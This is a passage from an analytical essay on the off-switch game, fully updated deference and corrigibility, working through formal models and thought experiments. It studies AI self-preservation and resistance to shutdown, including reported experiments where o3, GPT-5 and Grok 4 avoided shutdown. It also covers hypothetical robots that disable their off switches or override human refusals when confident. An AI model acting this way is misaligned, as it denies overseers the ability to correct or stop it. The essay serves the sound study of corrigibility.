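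Neth's argument refutes the guarantee but gives little indication of how often a machine would refuse. Suppose the machine with three plans expects that it will sometimes misread the answer as its opposite. Asking is still its best option unless it puts the chance of a misreading above about 36%.

Ordinary noise is less of a problem for the theorem. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends Good's result to evidence that shifts an agent's probabilities without making anything certain. Human behaviour is usually evidence of this kind, since it seldom shows for certain what someone wants.

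### Expected information gain

Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, draws a similar lesson in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*. He suggests that when people expect an uncertain machine to act carefully, they are really thinking of a machine that expects to *learn* more about its utility function. He measures this by how far the machine expects its beliefs to move over the next $m$ steps:

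$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\theta} P_{t+m}(\theta)\,\log\frac{P_{t+m}(\theta)}{P_t(\theta)}\right]$$

$P_t$ is the machine's beliefs now, and $P_{t+m}$ is its beliefs $m$ steps later. If the machine doesn't think anything will change its beliefs, this quantity is zero and the machine acts on the average, however uncertain it is. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that he talks about uncertainty because that is what a programmer would change in the code, but he agreed that uncertainty matters only while the machine has something left to learn.

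Cohen's measure is a better guide to careful behaviour than uncertainty, but it isn't quite right either. In the three-plan example, a reliable answer provides 0.97 bits of information. If plan C were worth 15 under both hypotheses, the answer would provide just as many bits, but the machine would choose C whatever the answer, so it would gain nothing by asking. Information helps with a decision only if it could change that decision and arrives before the machine has to make it.

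Cohen adds that expected information gain goes to zero "pretty fast", referring to a 2019 paper he wrote with Catt and Hutter. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* studies an agent that is more likely to explore an unknown environment the more it expects to learn, and proves that its probability of exploring tends to zero. If the agent's prior has finite entropy (a finite amount of uncertainty), there is only a finite amount of information to gain, and the agent eventually gains nearly all of it. The proof concerns uncertainty about environments, but the same reasoning applies to uncertainty about utility functions.

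Shah objected that the theorem describes only the limit, not how fast it is reached. Cohen replied that he believed the total expected gain over all time was finite, so that the gain at time $t$ would shrink faster than $1/t$. He gave no proof, and a finite total wouldn't by itself guarantee this rate, because it allows occasional gains much larger than $1/t$.

So the gain eventually runs out, but that may take a long time. For example, picking out one of $10^{400}$ equally likely Minecraft houses would take more than 1,300 yes-or-no answers.

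The gain can also end while the machine is still uncertain. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about someone's optimal behaviour doesn't determine their reward function. A machine that had learned everything it could from that behaviour would keep using the average of the remaining hypotheses. Michael Cohen therefore thinks that the machine must know the true utility function well by the time it stops learning. Shah thinks it is too strict to require the machine to be able to find the *best* policy. A household robot that never finds the ideal cleaning schedule is fine if it cleans fairly regularly.

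### The problem of scale

A machine that acts on an average also has to compare the size of utilities across hypotheses, and as the paperclip and staple example showed, preferences alone don't settle this. The choice between the three plans likewise depends on the scale of hypothesis 2's utilities:

| Hypothesis 2 multiplied by | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.6 | 1.6 | A |
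| 1 | −2 | 1.8 | 2 | C |
| 1.1 | −2.8 | 2.28 | 2.08 | B |
| 10 | −74 | 45 | 9.2 | B |

Each of the three plans is best on some scale, and B beats C once the multiplier exceeds 1.05. Adding a constant to hypothesis 2's utilities would not change the ranking, because it would raise every plan's expected utility by the same amount.

A fully reliable answer removes the problem because it leaves only one hypothesis, whose scale no longer matters. But if the machine must give something up to get the answer, it first has to decide whether asking is worthwhile, and that decision depends on the scales of the hypotheses.

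Philosophers have the same difficulty with moral uncertainty, where you must act without knowing which moral theory is right. One popular proposal is to maximize *expected choiceworthiness*, which is the average of the values the theories give an option, weighted by each theory's probability. $\bar{U}$ averages over hypotheses about human preferences in the same way.

*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) illustrates this with a lottery winner who may give the money to an effective malaria charity or to relatives. On an impartial theory, which has probability 0.4, giving to the charity is worth 1,000 and giving to relatives is worth 10. On a theory that favours family, which has probability 0.6, the values are 40 and 60. Giving to the charity therefore has an expected value of 424, compared with 40 for giving to relatives, although the lottery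 winner thinks the theory that favours family is more likely. With these values, the charity would have the higher expected value as long as the probability of the impartial theory was above about 2%.

Makins calls this effect *swamping*. The averaging that produces it is also attractive, since a machine ought to take unlikely but serious harms into account, just as people wear seatbelts because an unlikely accident would be very bad. But nothing within the two theories establishes that 1,000 on one scale is really more than 60 on the other, which philosophers call the problem of *intertheoretic comparison*. A badly scaled hypothesis could therefore control almost everything a machine did, even if the machine rated that hypothesis as probably false.

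### Ways of fixing the scale

The simplest proposal is *range normalization*, the 0-to-1 scale used earlier for the office robot. For the three plans, the averages become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and about 0.56 for C, so the machine picks A. If the original numbers were comparable across hypotheses, this is a bad result, because A could lead to a loss of 20.

Range normalization also lets irrelevant options affect the choice. Suppose we add a plan D that is worth −90 under hypothesis 1 and −20 under hypothesis 2. No sensible machine would choose D, but it stretches the scale of hypothesis 1, so that A, B and C, which used to be far apart, now score 1, 0.85 and 0.92. The machine then switches from A to B. A designer could avoid this by setting the scale with the best and worst possible outcomes instead of the currently available options. But the designer would have to specify those outcomes under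 every hypothesis, and a mistake about them would affect every decision.

*Variance normalization* rescales the utilities to have the same spread under each hypothesis, measured across all the options and not just the two extremes. If we weight the plans equally, it also picks A from the original three and switches to B when we add D. A machine could avoid comparing utilities across hypotheses by acting on the most probable one, but it would then choose A however much harm A might do under hypothesis 2.

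A machine that learns from behaviour can also use people's mistakes as evidence. People are more likely to choose the worse of two options by accident when the difference matters little to them. Cao and colleagues model people's choices as partly random in this way. They prove that an observer can recover the reward function up to a constant by watching the same person under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

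This fixes the scale only if the observer already knows how random the person's choices are. If the rewards and the randomness both doubled, the behaviour would look the same. A machine that assumed everyone was equally careful would therefore underestimate how much careless people care about outcomes.

Makins proposes that the person deciding ask how much they would want each option if a given theory were true, instead of comparing the theories' own numbers. All the values then measure the strength of one person's desires, so an unlikely theory that assigns huge numbers has a huge influence only if the person would care that much if it were true. The philosopher Richard Bradley argues that comparing desires across different suppositions is confused. Makins replies that people do it all the time, as when they find a trip to the beach attractive if it is sunny and unattractive if it rains.

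The proposal is harder to apply to Russell's machine, which has no desires of its own to consult. Somebody else would have to judge how much is at stake under each hypothesis, and the person the machine is helping may find most of those hypotheses very strange. For example, someone who has always disliked staples can't easily say how much they would want a staple if they loved staples.

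## When does an uncertain maximizer accept being switched off?

The chess program described earlier had a reason to disable its off switch. A machine that is uncertain about what people want can treat their decision to stop it as evidence that its plan is bad. By the value-of-information theorem, it should usually prefer to have that evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) shows when this gives a machine a reason to keep its off switch.

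### The game

A robot is considering one action on a human's behalf. Let $U$ be the action's utility for the human, with negative values meaning harm. The human knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can *act* at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. This is worth $U$.
- It can *switch itself off*, which is worth 0.
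- It can *defer*, which means telling the human what it plans to do and waiting. The human then either lets it go ahead, for $U$, or switches it off, for 0.

As in any assistance game, the robot and the human have the same payoff.

Suppose the human is rational, and so lets the robot go ahead when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Deferring then yields whichever is larger, $U$ or 0. The robot doesn't know $U$, so it has to compare averages:

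$$\text{Defer:} \quad E[\max(U, 0)]$$

$$\text{Best of acting and switching off:} \quad \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

$\max(U,0)$ is always at least as large as both $U$ and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both $E[U]$ and 0, so deferring is never the worse choice. Deferring beats acting by $E[\max(-U,0)]$, the expected harm that the human prevents, and beats switching off by $E[\max(U,0)]$, the expected benefit that the human allows. If the robot thinks the action might help and might harm, both amounts are above zero and it strictly prefers to defer, even if it is almost sure that the action would help.

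Russell's *Human Compatible* has an example, which Neth restates, of a robot assistant that could book an expensive hotel for its owner. The robot thinks the booking's utility is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Doing nothing is worth 0, and booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 60% chance that the owner will approve, and the hotels the owner would approve are worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Deferring beats booking by 8 because it avoids the 40% chance of booking a hotel the owner would dislike, which would have an average utility of −20.

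The robot is still fully maximizing expected utility when it defers. Like the chess program, it calculates the expected utility of each of its three options and picks the highest. It lets its owner stop it because that option scores best, and it would disable its switch if acting scored best instead.

A robot with a fixed objective gains nothing by deferring to its owner. If it is certain that the hotel is worth 10, booking and deferring to a rational owner are both worth 10. Any chance that the owner will mistakenly refuse makes booking better. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to make a robot accept shutdown by adding terms to its utility function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the best result as a robot that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

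It also matters that the human's decision depends on $U$. Suppose waiting gave the hotel robot a 50% chance of losing power to lightning. Waiting would then be worth only 5, and the robot would book at once. Lightning is as likely to stop a good booking as a bad one, so it carries no information about the owner's preferences.

### Human error

Real people sometimes make the wrong decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to have the car show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

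We can add mistakes to Russell's hotel example ourselves. Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the hotel is good or bad. Correct decisions are worth 18 on average. If the owner always chose wrongly, they would refuse every good hotel and approve every bad one, which would be worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Deferring is therefore worth

$$18(1-e) - 8e = 18 - 26e$$

This is more than the 10 for booking at once if $e$ is below 8/26, or about 0.31. So asking is worthwhile if the owner is wrong a quarter of the time, but not a third of the time.

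The same calculation works for any distribution. Let $G$ be the expected benefit $E[\max(U,0)]$ and $L$ the expected harm $E[\max(-U,0)]$. The robot defers only while

$$e < \frac{\min(G, L)}{G + L}$$

The limit can't exceed one half, which it reaches when the expected benefit and harm are equal. It approaches zero as the robot becomes confident that the action is good on balance, because $L$ is then small compared with $G$. A robot that expects little harm from its plan will therefore bypass even a very reliable human.

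This assumes that people make mistakes equally often whatever is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people mostly go wrong when the choice matters little. The probability that the human lets the robot go ahead is

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant and $\beta$ measures how irrational the human is. With $\beta = 10$, the owner would refuse a hotel worth 10 about 27% of the time, but a hotel worth 40 less than 2% of the time. By our calculation, this owner makes the wrong choice about 14% of the time overall, and deferring to them is worth 16.5. Deferring to someone who was wrong 14% of the time regardless of the stakes would be worth only 14.4. The same error rate does less than half as much damage when the errors fall on unimportant choices.

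If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

$C$ is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done, and $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. The term with the minus sign is what the robot would expect to lose if it were overruled at random. The benefit of deferring to the human can outweigh this loss only if the human's decisions respond to $U$ and the robot is uncertain enough for those decisions to be informative.

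Too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, because it has to choose which action to propose and will choose badly if it ignores good evidence about what people want. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots produced the most value when they were exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty strengthened their incentive to defer but reduced the value they produced, and the loss was larger when they had more actions to choose from.

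### Which mistakes matter

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that normal distributions and this particular model of human error are often unrealistic. They allowed the robot to have any beliefs about $U$, and they let the chance of human error differ between good and bad actions. In their analysis, the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability $p$ that the action is good, its average benefit $g$ if good, its average harm $h$ if bad, and the probabilities $r_g$ and $r_b$ that the human decides correctly in each case. Deferring is worth

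$$p\,r_g\,g - (1-p)(1-r_b)\,h$$

For the hotel this comes to $18r_g - 8(1-r_b)$. Booking without asking yields 10. Deferring yields 14 if the owner approves every good hotel and half the bad ones, but only 9 if the owner refuses every bad hotel and half the good ones. Mistaken approvals alone can't make asking worse than booking, because the robot would otherwise have booked the bad hotels anyway. But an owner who refuses more than 44% of the good ones gives the robot a reason to stop asking. A robot that assigns its plan a high expected value is therefore most likely to bypass an overcautious supervisor, which is awkward because many people would want a powerful machine to have a cautious one.

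Wängberg and colleagues' formula uses one average for the benefits and another for the harms, so in general it is exact only if the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how much is at stake. They present it as covering any pattern of human error, which is too broad. For the owner with $\beta = 10$, it gives 14.6, but the true value is 16.5.

Asking may also lower the payoff, for example by causing delay. The original game assumes that it doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) notes that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results depend on this assumption. The hotel robot would stop asking its rational owner if each question lowered the payoff by more than 8.

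### A robot that knows things the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. This assumption is least plausible for the machines people worry about most, which may have more sensors and think faster than their supervisors. Garber and colleagues therefore studied a version in which each player sees only part of the situation. They found that the robot may avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

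In one of their examples, an assistant writes code to delete some files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows whether its code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
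| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes a computer running version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 fails without doing much damage. If nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0.

Suppose the assistant always asks, and the person doesn't know which code they have been offered. If they have version 1.0, the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 to them on average, so they refuse. If they have version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so they accept. The code runs only on version 2.0, so the average payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

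The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. When asked, the person still refuses on version 1.0 and accepts on version 2.0. The code runs in every case except the one where it would crash the computer, for an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does better. So the best assistant runs code without asking a rational person half the time, because if it asked about legacy code, a person with version 1.0 would refuse code that would have helped them.

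They also prove that the assistant can always defer if it knows nothing useful that the human doesn't, and that it never needs to defer if the human knows nothing useful that it doesn't. Giving the human more information can make the best assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always asks if the human can see only the first digit of the version. If the human can see the whole number, the best assistant asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking. The extra information lets the pair avoid the single worst outcome and run the code in every other case, but only if the assistant sometimes acts alone.

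An assistant that can tell the human everything it has seen can always defer without losing anything. In the file example, if the assistant could say which code it had written, it could always defer, and the average payoff would rise to 2. But a limited channel can make an assistant defer less. The longer version, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), describes games in which allowing one more possible message changes the assistant's best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. In these games the assistant sees one of three things, two of which are rare but high-stakes. If it can send no information, its best policy is to defer every time. With two possible messages, it uses them to tell the human which rare case it has seen, and acts without deferring in the common case. With three, it can report everything, and it always defers again.

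Garber and colleagues also considered a less sophisticated human, who draws no conclusions from the fact that the assistant is asking. Giving this person more information can lower the payoff, so an assistant that could choose what the person sees might prefer to show them less.

The assistant avoids shutdown only when doing so raises the human's expected payoff. But Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about, in which case avoiding shutdown to maximize it may do harm. They leave open how often situations like their examples occur in practice.

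Adding a second robot complicates things further. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) let two robots each choose between acting and asking for supervision. When the robots were unsure whether their interests conflicted with each other, one of them sometimes became more willing to accept supervision as the human became less rational.

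### Neth's objection

Neth's reasons for doubting that a machine will always value learning, described earlier, are also reasons to doubt that it will defer. He adds that even a machine that values learning might doubt that what we tell it reflects our preferences. Someone might mishear an answer, and people lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves.

Neth's example is a more confident hotel robot, which thinks the booking's utility is between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring to a perfectly reliable owner is worth 40.5. With so little to gain, the robot stops deferring if it thinks there is more than about a 1.2% chance that the owner's answer is misleading. Our formula for human error gives the same limit with $G = 40.5$ and $L = 0.5$. Neth points out that for any chance of error above zero, we could construct a similar case by making the robot more confident.

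This doesn't contradict the theorem about free information, because a robot that defers has to do what the owner says, whereas one that only learns the answer can still choose for itself. If answers are misleading 2% of the time, Neth's robot is willing to hear the owner's answer, but after a no it still assigns about a 16% probability to the owner liking the hotel. The owner would gain much more from a good hotel than they would lose from a bad one, so booking still has an expected utility of about 2.8, and the robot books it.

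Neth accepts that this is sensible behavior for a robot with a reasonable prior, as with the toddler in the car. But objective uncertainty was supposed to help designers because they find it hard to write down the right reward function, and writing down the right prior is presumably just as hard. If a robot with a strange prior is confident in a terrible plan, it will dismiss people's protests as mistakes. In a case Neth borrows from Russell, a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it is confident enough that people would want this, it will go ahead without asking.

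Neth concludes that strong assumptions make it possible to prove that a machine will defer but may not be true of real machines, while weaker assumptions that fit more machines don't prove much.

I think Neth is right that there is no guarantee, but defenders have some replies to the broader worry.

One is that his robot can lose very little by being wrong, since the worst hotel means a loss of only 10. Suppose instead that a plan is worth 40 if it goes well but has a 1% chance of a disaster worth −1,000. Its expected utility is 29.6, so a robot that couldn't ask would carry it out. But the expected harm is 10 and the expected benefit 39.6, so a robot that can ask defers as long as it thinks people are wrong less than about 20% of the time. A robot that is 99% sure a plan is good can still have a strong incentive to ask, provided it accounts for the remaining 1%.

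A robot can also check an answer by repeating the question. If people answer wrongly 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, asking three times and following the majority reduces the error rate to about 0.7%, which is low enough even for Neth's confident robot if asking has no downside. Repetition would help with errors caused by a noisy microphone, but not with an owner who is lying or self-deceived, because they would probably give the same answer each time.

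Defenders may also say that failures to defer would be rare. Neth answers that a single failure could be catastrophic if it led to something irreversible, and that misleading signals are so common among people that we have no good reason to expect failures to be rare. The second answer seems weaker to me, because misleading signals, though common, stop a robot from deferring only if they are common *relative to* the harm it thinks it might do.

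### A shutdown request as a warning

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related reply to a different argument. In 2024 Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably prevent people from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the proof describes the agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to shut down. He compares the agent to a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to.

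On Thorstad's view, a request to shut down is a credible sign that something terrible may happen if the agent continues, especially if people can also express how worried they are. In the example with a 1% chance of disaster, suppose people object 95% of the time if the plan would be disastrous and 5% of the time otherwise. After an objection, the probability of disaster rises from 1% to about 16%, and the plan's expected utility falls from 29.6 to about −127. Because the plan's expected utility is now negative, the robot has no reason to resist being switched off.

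The reply works only if the robot starts with a reasonable prior. If it had assigned the disaster a probability of one in a million, the same objection would raise this to about one in 50,000, and the robot would carry on. Thorstad acknowledges that his opponents could assume an agent that is badly confused about human preferences, or mostly unconcerned with them, but he thinks they need to defend that assumption. Neth would presumably say that designers have to rule out such an agent. I find Thorstad's position more plausible for existential catastrophe, his subject, than for orange skies, because a machine that knows much about people could easily be wrong about how much they like a blue sky but is unlikely to be nearly certain that they don't mind dying.

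Thorstad discusses an experiment on how existing language models respond to shutdown requests. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When they were instructed to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that complying took priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining *how* to shut down eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

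So clear requests make a large difference, as we would expect from Thorstad's argument. But the models may just have been following the most explicit instruction they had. A robot in the off-switch game defers because it treats the request as evidence about what people want, and the experiment doesn't show that the models did this.

The game has only one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn about $U$ from that source and decide for itself. If the hotel robot's owner were wrong 10% of the time, deferring would be worth 15.4. But if the robot could learn exactly what the owner wanted from their old hotel reviews, it could expect 18 by disabling the switch and reading them.

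## What remains of deference once the agent has learned all it can?

In the off-switch game, a robot has a reason to defer only while its owner knows something it doesn't. As the robot learns, that reason gets weaker. In each row below, the hotel robot still expects the booking to be worth 10 on average, but it considers a narrower range of values possible, all equally likely.

| Possible values of the booking | The robot asks if the owner's error rate is below |
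|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 31% |
| −10 to 30 | 10% |
| −2 to 22 | 0.8% |
| 5 to 15 | 0% |

In the last row, the owner has no bad booking left to prevent. Booking at once is worth 10, while asking an owner who is wrong 5% of the time is worth 9.5, so the robot books without asking.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. In his article *updated deference*, he argues that the problem affects an agent's behaviour long before the agent finishes learning.

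### The sixth option

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that thinks the right utility function must be $U_1$, $U_2$ or $U_3$. People actually want something else, $V$. The AI believes that whichever of its three functions is right, people left to themselves would score fairly well on it. It starts to optimize $U_1$, sees that its programmers are about to switch it off, and concludes that the right function must be $U_2$ or $U_3$, with equal probability.

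Yudkowsky gives no numbers, but suppose the AI would score 100 by optimizing the right function and 0 by optimizing a wrong one, while people would score 60 without it. Its options are then worth:

| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Keep optimizing $U_1$ | 0 |
| Switch to $U_2$ | 50 |
| Switch to $U_3$ | 50 |
| Divide its efforts between $U_2$ and $U_3$ | 50 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 60 |
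| Avoid shutdown, find out which function is right, then optimize it | 100 |

Shutting down is the best of the first five options, even though people are worse optimizers than the AI. But the sixth is better still, and would remain so if the AI expected to identify the right function only 70% of the time. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

One reader of the article objected that people wouldn't have to manage without the AI's help after a shutdown, since they would probably restart an improved version. If the improved version would score 95, the AI should shut down unless it is more than 95% sure of finding the right function itself. But people would build the new version to pursue $V$, so the AI would favor this only if it expected pursuing $V$ to score well under $U_2$ or $U_3$.

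Yudkowsky argues that a designer who tried to remove the sixth option by making the AI believe it can't learn which function is right would also remove its reason to defer. If people's behaviour depends on the right function, the AI can learn about it by watching them, and if not, the AI has no reason to think they would do better. The AI averages over any uncertainty that no observation can resolve, and then acts as though it had a fixed objective.

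Yudkowsky thinks the AI would need to believe that its reasoning will go wrong even after it has taken people's protests into account. That is a strange belief, because an agent that learns of a mistake would naturally correct it and carry on. He suggests looking for help in decision theory puzzles where whatever an agent decides turns out to be wrong, but he doesn't claim to have a solution.

### Aligned but not corrigible

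*Corrigibility* is an agent's willingness to let its operators correct it or shut it down. An agent can lack it and still do no harm. Suppose the hotel robot has narrowed its estimate of the booking's value to between 5 and 15, and the true value is 12. If the owner misreads the price and refuses, a robot that books anyway does what the owner would have wanted. Rohin Shah describes an AI like this as aligned but not corrigible, and he doesn't find fully updated deference a very compelling objection to objective uncertainty.

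This assumes that the robot has learned all of the right function. Many people care about having the final say as well as about the hotel, and a robot that had learned this would count it as a reason not to overrule them.

The dangerous case is a robot that is just as confident but wrong. Suppose the hotel belongs to the owner's former husband and staying there would be worth −30, but the robot's model cannot represent facts of this kind. The owner says no. The robot gives zero probability to any value below 5, so it can only interpret the refusal as a mistake, however many times the owner repeats it. It therefore ignores the off switch in the kind of case where the switch is most useful.

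### Carey's sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs a series of small games in which a programming error has this effect. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth 2 in the first case and −50 in the second. The human knows $\theta$ and recommends an action. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong and gave the robot $2 + 52\theta$ as the value of the risky action.

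A robot with this error estimates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. In 5% of cases the sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1, so the action loses 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The payoff in every other case is at most 2, so better advice from the human can't make the average positive.

Carey then tries several remedies:

| Change to the game | What the faulty robot does | Best average payoff for the human |
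|---|---|---|
| The human can tell the robot to shut down | Ignores the instruction | Negative |
| The robot's code forces it to obey that instruction | Shuts down | Positive (at least 0.9) |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the situation where the human can give the instruction | Avoids it | Negative |
| The robot also gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a robot without the error | 0 |
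| The reward equals what the robot would expect from carrying on, and avoidance costs a little | Shuts down | Positive (at least 0.9) |
| The same reward, but avoidance brings a small gain | Avoids the situation | Negative |

The last two rows test *utility indifference*, Stuart Armstrong's idea, which is meant to leave the robot with no preference about being shut down. Carey's version depends on whether the robot loses slightly more than it gains by avoiding the button, and it might well gain a little by using the button's hardware for something else. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces MIRI's more recent account of the problem, describes a similar weakness. An AI indifferent between carrying on and shutting down would stop being indifferent after any setback, because carrying on would now be worth less, and it would have a reason to press the button itself.

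All of Carey's sign-error games assume that the faulty robot assigns zero probability to the error. This assumption matters because a robot that gave the error a 10% probability would obey a recommendation to play safe. Carey's human chooses at random less than 1% of the time and otherwise recommends the best action, so the recommendation would raise the robot's probability that the risky action was disastrous from 5% to at least 91%.

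Carey objects that this sort of remedy requires a robot to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter. Exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable, so engineers would have to use approximations, which could have their own errors. In another example, a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. It watches the human repeatedly choose the good one, correctly predicts "the action" every time, and passes a test meant to detect faulty models. It then performs the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot has learned to ignore the off switch even though it appears to understand people perfectly.

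None of this contradicts the original theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about $\theta$ are correct given the evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* leaves the effects of a faulty model to future work. Carey chose the 10% error rate and the loss of 50, so the examples show that such failures are possible but don't estimate how common they would be. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate over whether a robot's departures from obedience are a feature, as Milli and colleagues had argued, or a bug, as Carey had.

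Carey would rather have a small, separate shutdown module, with code simple enough to verify, that works even if the programmers have made serious mistakes elsewhere. The rest of the system would need to have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it.

### Russell's reply

In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its makers try to shut it down, pointing out that it doesn't yet know which colour they like. It asks them, learns that the answer is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain about human preferences and learned about them correctly, but it was only ever uncertain about what colour the paperclips should be.

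Russell replied that an AI would behave like this only if its designers had given zero probability to every goal except paperclips in one colour or another. An AI that started with a broad prior would become more confident gradually, and in the meantime it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops looking for evidence when finding more is no longer worth the effort, which can happen while it is still uncertain. It can also anticipate that point and protect itself until then.

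Russell also applied the off-switch theorem to the sixth option. An AI that plans to stay on and keep observing should announce that plan and let people veto it, unless it is already certain what they would decide. This is a good reply if people's decision is the AI's only source of information. But the hotel robot that could read its owner's old reviews expected to gain 2.6 by disabling the switch, so it would defer only if it thought losing the switch would harm the owner by more than that. Russell's reply again depends on what the robot initially believes about people, including how much they mind losing control.

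He added that if an AI's final utility function were only 0.1% different from the true one, people would still get at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve on their own. The 99.9% figure holds if "0.1% different" describes the result after the AI has maximized its function. A function that is 99.9% right in ordinary situations may do much worse when maximized, as the planner that neglected clean air did.

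Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human values is much simpler than a full description of them, so he agrees that Russell's approach makes some progress. But he thinks the progress is towards an AI that people would never need to correct, and that if the rule has a mistake, the AI still won't let anyone fix it. Alexander declined to say whether Yudkowsky or Russell was right, but suggested that they really disagree about whether an AI could end up with an *uncorrectably* wrong model of what people want.

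### Vendrov and Christiano

Ivan Vendrov defends objective uncertainty by looking again at Yudkowsky's three functions. The true function $V$ isn't among them, so the AI gives it a probability of zero. Vendrov says any supporter of the approach would agree that this is fatal, but he considers it a separate problem from fully updated deference. If $V$ is one of the three, he argues, people should want the AI to stay on whenever it is right that shutting down would make things worse. If it is wrong about that, it has made an ordinary mistake, which more capable AIs should make less often.

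One reader replied that greater capability wouldn't help an AI with a bad prior, because the AI would judge its mistakes by that prior and find none. That seems right, but Vendrov had already set bad priors aside. He is more worried that developers will select AIs for their ability to get things done and neglect whether their beliefs are accurate. An AI could then be powerful and still badly wrong about whether to shut down.

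Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepts much of this but thinks it leaves the main difficulty unsolved. Many researchers expect that no one will find a method of learning human values that gives the right answer even with unlimited data, and they hoped that a corrigible AI would let them manage without one. Fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about the objective doesn't remove the need for such a method, because once the AI has used up the evidence, the outcome depends entirely on whether its learning method was right.

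This seems the most accurate statement of what the argument proves, and it leaves open how long people have before the evidence runs out. Christiano reports that Russell thinks cognitive science may be able to keep up with progress in AI, so that the best available model of human values is always good enough for the AIs of the time. Christiano finds this mostly plausible if the approach only has to work for a short period, or if AI does much of the cognitive science. He is less convinced that uncertainty addresses the worst outcomes. If an AI that knew much about people killed everyone, the reason wouldn't be that it was unsure whether they would mind.

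The language models in the shutdown tests described earlier weren't following a designer's explicit probability distribution over human utility functions, so the tests give little indication of what happens when such a distribution narrows. Commenters on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* also disagree about whether the models that resisted were just confused about their instructions.

### Deference that does not depend on uncertainty

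The off-switch result also assumes that the AI is already trying to maximize a human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that getting an AI to do this is an unsolved problem, and offers a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions Elliott Thornley's alternative, an agent that has no preference between shorter and longer futures. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps uncertainty but combines it with incomplete preferences, meaning that the agent doesn't rank some options against each other, and with utilities ranked so that no amount of a lower one can outweigh a higher one.

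Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also ranks utilities, but uses ordinary numbers. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five scores:

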